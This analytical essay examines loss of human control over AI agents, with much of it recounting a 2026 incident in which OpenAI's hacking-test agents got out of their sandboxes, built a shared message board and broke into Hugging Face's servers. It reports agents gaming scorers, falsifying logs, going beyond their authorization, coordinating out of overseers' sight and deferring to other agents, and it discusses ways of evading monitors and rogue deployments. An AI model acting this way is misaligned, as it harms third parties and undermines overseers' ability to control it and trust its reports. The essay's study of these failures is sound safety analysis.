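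Fairly simple rules can help a lot when apps conflict. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) describes a testbed where two apps repeatedly issued contradictory commands. Giving one app priority made download speeds 78% less variable without reducing the network's total throughput. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) reports a simulation in which managing conflicts reduced violations by 34.6 percentage points and saved energy. *xTRUCE* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which four agents with different aims can only make proposals and a separate arbiter sits between them and the network.

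A network is harder to protect when most of its agents agree and are wrong. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez et al., 2026) simulates a "signalling storm", in which a cell fails and many devices try to reconnect through its neighbour. Their requests block the channels that manage the neighbouring cell, so ordinary data stops flowing. The overloaded cell then looks idle to software that monitors only data traffic. An energy-saving agent relying on that data might switch off capacity and turn congestion into an outage.

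Four of the five agents in the simulation, including the energy saver, made this mistake, while the fifth, which monitored connection attempts, was right. A filter that distrusted agents for disagreeing with the others ranked all four mistaken agents above the correct one. Chergui and colleagues' own method compares each agent's report with what an agent seeing the same data should have concluded, and it led to the right action in every trial. They deliberately made the scenario difficult, with only the fifth agent's training covering signalling storms. The agents also ran on very small language models, so the result doesn't indicate how often larger ones would fail. But it shows that having more agents check each other may not help if they share a blind spot.

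The same paper applies a result from game theory to agents with diverging goals. Suppose the state of the network is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sending a report always prefers a response that differs by Δ from the one the receiver would choose. The receiver knows this and discounts exaggerated reports. The largest number of distinct messages the sender can credibly use is

N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/Δ)⌉

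where the outer brackets mean rounding up. If Δ is 0.05, there are three credible messages, such as "low", "medium" and "high". At 0.1 there are two, and from 0.25 there is only one, which conveys nothing. A faster connection wouldn't help. Real language models may be more honest, or more gullible, than the perfectly calculating agents in this theory.

Another risk is that agents plan for the average case. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh et al., 2025) describes a test in which two agents negotiated over network capacity, one of them on behalf of a service that needed responses within 10 milliseconds. When the agents judged proposals by average delay, they broke that limit 11 times in 200 trials. When they planned for the worst cases, they never broke it, but they saved less energy. An operator that judged its agents mainly by the electricity bill would therefore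 prefer the ones that broke the limit.

Delegation had clear benefits in other tests. *Agentic AI for Intent-driven Optimization in Cell-free O-RAN* (Shokouhi, 2026) reports simulations in which agents in energy-saving mode used 41.93% fewer active radio units than three alternative methods, while a separate agent checked that users still got their minimum data rates. *Agentic Open RAN* (2026) describes an emergency scenario in which agents protected the worst-served users because someone had given them that aim. Download speeds near the bottom of the range rose by 20%, while those near the top fell by about half.

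These experiments took place in simulations and test networks, and the failures came from narrow aims or missing information. They support the claim that delegating to agents can cause unintended harm, but they don't test whether operators would gradually lose the ability to take back control.

### Two outages without AI

Two large failures of conventional software better show how hard it can be to regain control. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook's engineers later explained that a maintenance command had accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

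An automatic safety measure then made things worse. Facebook's address servers, which help other computers find its services, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. That made sense when one server was faulty, since others could take over, but this time they all withdrew at once.

The outage also disabled many of the tools that engineers would normally have used to fix it. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security, meant to keep intruders out, slowed them down.

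In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Withdrawing it didn't repair computers that could no longer start properly, so technicians had to fix many of them one by one. Six days later, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the affected systems were running again.

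Automation spread both errors far faster than people could repair them, but people did repair them because they understood the systems and could get to the machines. An operator that had let its engineers go after years of reliable automation would have recovered more slowly. In this way, gradual delegation could turn an ordinary fault into something closer to loss of control. Both outages were sudden and millions of users noticed straight away, but a slow decline in the quality of decisions might attract much less attention.

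### Weapons that a state might be unable to recall

A government could also give up control on purpose. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about AI agents that plan and carry out a state's cyberattacks without human direction. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one. They criticise much of the literature on loss of control, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, for showing that catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how it would happen.

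Their explanation begins with deterrence. States already use cyberattacks to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies. An autonomous agent could serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates even if an enemy has killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. This might appeal especially to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Since no state wants to be the last to have such a weapon, some may deploy one before testing it properly.

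A malfunctioning robot tank eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software doesn't. If an agent had spread copies of itself across many networks, its owners might never be sure they had found them all. The designers of a dead hand also have to decide whether to include a reliable recall signal. An enemy might discover the signal and use it to disarm the weapon, but without one the designers can't correct their own mistakes.

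Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile to work. They answer that networks are more orderly than battlefields, and that WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs from 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage even though they could not adapt. These cases show that simple software can do great harm, but not that a much larger AI system could spread as easily.

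NotPetya also gives states a reason to be careful. Western governments attribute it to the Russian military, yet it hit Russian companies too, including the oil company Rosneft. A state that releases a weapon it can't recall puts its own hospitals and power stations at risk. That risk should deter most governments in peacetime, though perhaps not one that expects to lose a war.

Militaries could also lose control gradually. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military AI may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on autonomous cyberweapons would work, because states could develop them secretly and inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. They recommend keeping these weapons away from proxy groups, improving defences, and making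 sure people can still run water and power systems by hand.

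## What OpenAI's agents did between May and July 2026

People on every side of the argument cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which the company summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

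### The test

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its newest models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which would leave roughly 270 or more tasks with no proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether an agent had the right flag, not how it got the flag. If the estimate is correct, models had probably already earned credit for 70 or more tasks without solving them as intended, because there were fewer than 270 tasks that no model had earned credit for.

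Each agent was supposed to work alone, in its own sandbox, without internet access. But all the agents could reach Artifactory, the shared service for software packages, which had its own internet connection for downloading them. OpenAI had also switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

In July OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Most of the attack came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, though with more safeguards.

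### From a missing file to an outage

The trouble started two months earlier, during training, with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there.

On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that some other agent might have it and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

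By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. The same day, agents with another route online found Hugging Face users' publicly exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but agents were already misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before that attack. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

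On 26 June, agents taking the hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. The staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken it over, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or realise how much communication between agents mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

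*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's report, calls the handling of these early signs by far the biggest failure. Staff had more than once seen agents communicating, and nobody treated it as a serious problem. Later events support this criticism. The agents that built the new message board ran on a model that had trained while the old board existed, so repairing Artifactory did not end the habit of communicating.

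### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents got back on the internet within about a day of the restart, through a different flaw in Artifactory. On 8 July they started leaving messages there again. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started what became the main board. It had concluded that the task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

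The agents quickly worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a correct answer for any task. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. Most of what they did over the next few days, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

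The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions. They targeted Hugging Face because it might hold data from earlier runs of the test. Early reports, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), said the agents were trying to steal the answers. METR and Redwood later told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the main reason was to learn about the scorer. Many agents were also looking for solutions, so the early reports were partly right.

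On 9 July an agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application became a base for later attacks, although Modal's own platform remained secure. On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board.

Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information, including credentials for the company's systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data.

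At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these agents' runs but don't know what it was. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it wasn't trying to stop it. Some agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### Disclosure

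Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found material in Artifactory left over from earlier agents' break-in, and used it to regain administrator control. Stopping a group of agents therefore does not necessarily undo its work.

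OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July in response to an alert about unusual activity. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

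The first announcement left many questions open. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI answered calls for more information by promising a technical report, without giving a date. OpenAI published the report about five weeks later.

### How the agents worked together

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

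OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were probably no more than about 6% of the total. But when Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, they found that over 90% took part. These agents weren't a random sample, because most agents that found the board had been looking for a way around an impossible task. Even so, an agent's chance of joining the attack seems to have depended heavily on whether it found the other agents.

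Agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for security flaws, some searched for credentials, and others coordinated. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 set up the board, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the new agent took over much of the organising. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on to others.

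It also appointed recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments, usually agents that had little budget left. Some recruiters pressured these agents heavily. One agent that tried to delay its experiment received a message urging it to keep its promise because the results could "save hundreds". From these experiments, the agents learned things about the scorer that no single agent could have used, because each agent's run ended before scoring began.

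The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another's work. An agent could own a piece of work, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents started using digital signatures to prove who had written a message. At least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. In one case, an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

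Many agents deferred to orders from other agents they had no particular reason to trust. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server asked the swarm to wait while it prepared to copy out data. Another agent reasoned, "Need respect JAN hold," using a short form of the first agent's name. An agent considering a risky experiment concluded, "We should obey collective." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover this. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

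Some agents began to treat the board's rules as a substitute for human permission. One had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service and noticed that no other agent had asked for a hold on using them. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

The agents also interfered with one another a great deal. One group's constant updates blocked another group's work on Hugging Face, and the first group ignored requests to pause. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered in time. Another agent found its files had changed despite its request to leave them alone, and rushed to restore them before the wrong program ran.

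Some experiments backfired. On 9 July one agent warned the others to stop a test after several volunteers fell silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Agents also persuaded others to speed up their plans by confidently predicting a wave of system restarts that never came.

By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way past the scorer they imagined. The incident is therefore better evidence that a swarm can break into systems than that it can organise itself efficiently. The swarm's size made up for a lot of wasted effort, because one agent's success was immediately available to hundreds of others.

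### Agents that held back

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. Higgins's view that the agents' behaviour was unexpected but not forbidden is therefore hard to defend, even if nobody had specifically told them to leave Hugging Face alone.

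A few agents did refuse to take certain actions. One saw that another agent had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and decided not to get involved. Another could have used its stolen access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to because of the ethical risks. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) points out that this agent kept using the access for other purposes.

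In another case, an agent discovered that it could send email through the application it had taken over. It considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the same one that had posted the Hugging Face credentials, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a researcher but not to breaking into a company.

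No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning) and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. An obvious way to report problems might help in future, though the agents that noticed they had no way to do so didn't look for one. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them.

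The agents put much more effort into deceiving the scorer than into deceiving people. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily spotted tests. Greenblatt writes in his summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most serious examples, an agent gave a misleading description of a malicious change it had submitted to Hugging Face.

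### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Training had rewarded some of the cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a security flaw that gave it access to the original, which it copied, and it received a high reward. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, although the site didn't allow this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model.

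The agents also rarely gave up. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board in July. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents were more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

OpenAI trains agents to share work through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes they carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, became much more common.

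In July this communication led some agents to stop thinking about what their own tasks required and start collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Whether agents like this had goals of their own is a separate question.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that this was no coincidence: "These issues caused each other." The objection is convincing because an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for a way around the rules, and a shared message board lets every other agent use whatever that agent finds. The agents had also built message boards before and after the outage. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models had generally tended to do this since at least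 May.

### The missing safeguards

OpenAI also points to safeguards that it normally uses in its products but left out of the test. After the incident, it created a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, using its products' instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold compared with its simpler research set-up. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

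The 100-fold figure is encouraging for OpenAI's customers, but it may not apply to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped running the internal research model by 25 July.

Even a large reduction might not be enough when so many agents are running. Cutting the 700 attackers by a factor of 100 would leave seven. Those seven, scattered among tens of thousands of agents, might never have found one another, but in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds. The safeguards could therefore have a larger or smaller effect on a swarm than on individual agents.

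The experiments also do not show that the model's underlying goals had improved. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* raises the concern that OpenAI is mistaking treatment of the symptoms for a cure. Instructions that keep an agent within bounds are useful, but a model that behaves well only with the right instructions is still risky to run without them.

OpenAI can't apply every product safeguard to its hacking tests, because the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe. To find out how well a model can hack, a company has to let it try, so the test environment has to be much more secure.

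### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym, restricted access to the internal model and delayed some of its training runs. It removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident took place. Its plan for preventing another incident has four parts:

- **Containment.** Riskier agents run in more isolated sandboxes, with separate network restrictions around the sandbox and the wider system. If one barrier fails, others should still hold.
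- **Monitoring.** OpenAI is extending its automatic checks of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing, after previously focusing on internal coding work. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.
- **Training.** Models will earn rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. They will also practise ignoring unauthorised instructions from other agents.
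- **Incident response.** OpenAI is setting clearer rules about which kinds of behaviour staff must report, and who can stop a test.

The change to training addresses the problem of impossible tasks, since an agent that can earn a reward for stopping has less reason to cheat. But it could also teach agents to give up too easily, or to call a hard task broken. OpenAI would need to know which tasks are impossible, which is probably difficult given the numbers from ExploitGym.

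OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It developed the system with hindsight, so the estimate doesn't show how well the system would catch a different kind of incident. Better alerts will also help only if the people who receive them stop the agents. In June, OpenAI had a warning that correctly identified the message board, but the test continued.

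According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its plan covers training as well as containment. But OpenAI wrote the plan itself, and its agreement with the outside investigators did not let them assess it.

### What the investigators could see

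Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the message boards from May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.

The agreement also ruled out assessing how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had recommended in July that independent investigations cover such questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For now, the explanation of how training produced the behaviour comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

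OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. They say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

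Forlini points out that even OpenAI's own report doesn't include the exact instructions the agents received. Wijk and colleagues describe those instructions but don't reproduce them in full, so outsiders can't check how clearly OpenAI had set the limits.

Some readers criticised the terms of the investigation in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report posted on LessWrong. One argued that this approach "would fail catastrophically" in a more dangerous case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first set of data proved inadequate.

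The roughly 285 transcripts available to the investigators during their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate. On the third visit, they received a set that they believe captured over 90% of the activity on the message board. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of their records. The investigators would have missed this finding, one of their most important, if OpenAI had held them to the two days originally planned.

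The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made mistakes, sometimes accepted the attackers' view of events, and may have made the swarm look better organised than it was. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

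## Whether agents pursue goals of their own

An agent may break into a server to get something it needs for an assigned task, or for some purpose of its own. The server's owner suffers the same break-in either way, but an agent that is overreaching on a task has no use for the server once the task ends, while an agent with a lasting goal would want to keep it and probably get more servers.

People disagree about whether the break-ins show agents pursuing goals of their own. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, advocates like Soares argue that the break-ins show agents are willing to "grab useful resources". So far the resource has been internet access, but next it might be energy or computing power. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world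 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company saw no evidence of a Claude model pursuing a goal of its own. Both could be right, since an agent can grab resources that are useful for a task and stop seeking them afterwards.

### Evidence that would settle it

In this section, an agent has a goal of its own if it keeps working towards an outcome after its assignment ends, or sacrifices the assignment to achieve that outcome. Wanting a high score doesn't qualify. Cheating for a score is a form of goal divergence, because developers don't intend it, but an agent that cares only about its score has no reason to keep stolen servers once the score can no longer change.

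| What happens | An agent overreaching on its task | An agent with a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Stops gathering access and computing power | Carries on |
| Taking a resource endangers its score | Usually leaves the resource alone | May take it anyway |
| The resource proves useless for the task | Loses interest | Keeps it |
| It starts an unrelated task | Begins afresh | Returns to the same aim |

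These tests are hard to apply. Developers usually shut an agent down when it submits its answer, so nobody sees what it would have done next. Whether an agent is knowingly giving up its score also depends on what it believes about the scoring, which may be wrong. And an agent with a lasting goal might behave well until it had a good opportunity, so good behaviour is weaker evidence about its goals than bad behaviour.

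Agents' written reasoning can help show whether they pursue goals of their own. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that the most advanced models studied relied on such reasoning for hard tasks, which makes it a reasonable guide to what they were doing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and that models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This fits overreach better than a hidden plan, though a model's rationale may not be the real reason for what it did.

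### The test applied to July

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons. They reported that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

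The classifying agents chose the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of attackers, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Roughly nine in ten therefore attacked Hugging Face mainly for something connected with passing the test. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, but the majority is large enough that a fair number of errors wouldn't change the overall finding.

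The agent that organised much of the cheating provides better evidence, because it got access that turned out to be useless. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its own test, and it assigned other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, even though the swarm had deep access to the company's servers by then. An agent that wanted servers for their own sake would probably have stayed interested.

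Another agent weighed its own score against the good of the group and chose its score. It had invented a type of experiment that would send the other agents information about the scorer after an agent had submitted its answer, and several agents soon tried it. The inventor prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission, but estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of ruining the inventor's result. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

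Other agents put the group's interests ahead of their own. One still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It worried about forfeiting its chance of passing, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero", and agreed. Like many of the volunteers, it had already seen the answer to its task illegitimately and expected the scorer to disqualify it.

This makes the sacrifices weaker evidence of a new goal, but it does not fully explain them. An agent that cared only about its score would have had no reason to help rather than give up. Once an agent thought it had failed, even a slight inclination to help other agents would be enough to make it do so. These agents also showed that inclination when helping required less sacrifice. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and one decided to build something for another agent partly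 for its intellectual value. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, which is a likely source of this inclination.

Not all the unassigned goals were bad. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Nobody had asked them to protect Hugging Face, and doing so wouldn't have helped them pass.

The agents' longest-lasting activity in July was the project on the message board. Cotra points out that their research projects continued through several agent "lifetimes", as agents passed on their notes before their runs ended. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too. A group can therefore pursue an aim for longer than any of its members, even if each member is only trying to pass its test and help the others. Stopping an individual agent would do little to stop the group if the notes remained.

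The agents' behavior in July looks mostly like overreach, though some also picked up a goal of helping the group, which was still trying to cheat on a test. Neither of the two main accounts describes an agent that kept seizing computers after its own test had finished. But the agents weren't running by then, so the most telling evidence, how they would have acted without a test to complete, doesn't exist.

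Researchers could get some of the evidence about an agent's motives by experiment. They could give the same model a task that has a solution, or tell it that nobody will check its method, and see whether it still attacks other companies. The outside investigators couldn't do this because they had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models involved in serious incidents and search their training data for similar behaviour. Training models without parts of that data and comparing the results could then show where a motive came from.

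### METR's assessment before the incident

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

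It concluded that agents "plausibly" had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how he collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were effective.

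Rein fooled or disabled monitors with modest effort, so an agent would have had a real opportunity to do the same. He still estimated that a hostile Claude would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because doing anything important takes many actions.

Most of the evidence on agents' motives came from cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in five, its deception could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

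The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is or which company has the worst agents. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and 21 of the 24 cases from public documents came from Anthropic's reports on its models. A company that publishes more will have more cases in the catalogue.

Cheating on tasks could give an agent a motive for a rogue deployment because, as 80,000 Hours explains, companies usually limit the computing power an agent can spend on a task. In one case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older AI model through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the results, then searched online for another model it could use for free. An agent with broader permissions might solve the same problem by starting extra copies of itself on the company's machines.

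A deployment like that would be rogue, since nobody would have approved it, but it would have no purpose once the task ended. 80,000 Hours describes rogue deployments as a way for models to pursue "their own goals". That description goes further than METR's finding on motive. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The assessment quickly became outdated, as METR expected. The July agents ran mostly on a model that OpenAI trained in May and June, and their teamwork and ambition went well beyond anything in the earlier catalogue. The pilot also depended on the companies' goodwill, since any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to the assessment.

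### Other break-ins and a borrowed wiki

Three break-ins by Anthropic's models are a test of how agents react when they learn that a target is real. The company had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to retrieve a piece of hidden information.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 released a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The third model, an internal one, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company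 had nothing to do with the exercise.

The third model's decision is hard to reconcile with a lasting desire for access, and the other two kept working on the assigned puzzle throughout. Anthropic therefore seems right that none had a goal of its own, though an agent without one can still take too little care over whom it harms. But the company is too generous to Opus 4.7. It says the model carried on after recognising a real system because it assumed this was part of the challenge, yet its own detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

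In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach alone doesn't show whether the agent had a goal beyond its task.

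The message board that OpenAI's agents made from an old German-language wiki could have arisen without any agent planning it, though it might also suggest a desire for a lasting base outside the company. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication during training often began when one agent left a note in an outside system, usually as a memory aid. Other agents then found the note and realised they could use the same place to collaborate.

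### How goals drift over a long run

Agents that start with the right goal might still lose it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* with a simulated investment fund. An agent received one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and then managed the money over many simulated quarters. Meanwhile it read news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as maximising profits, though none directly ordered it to switch goals.

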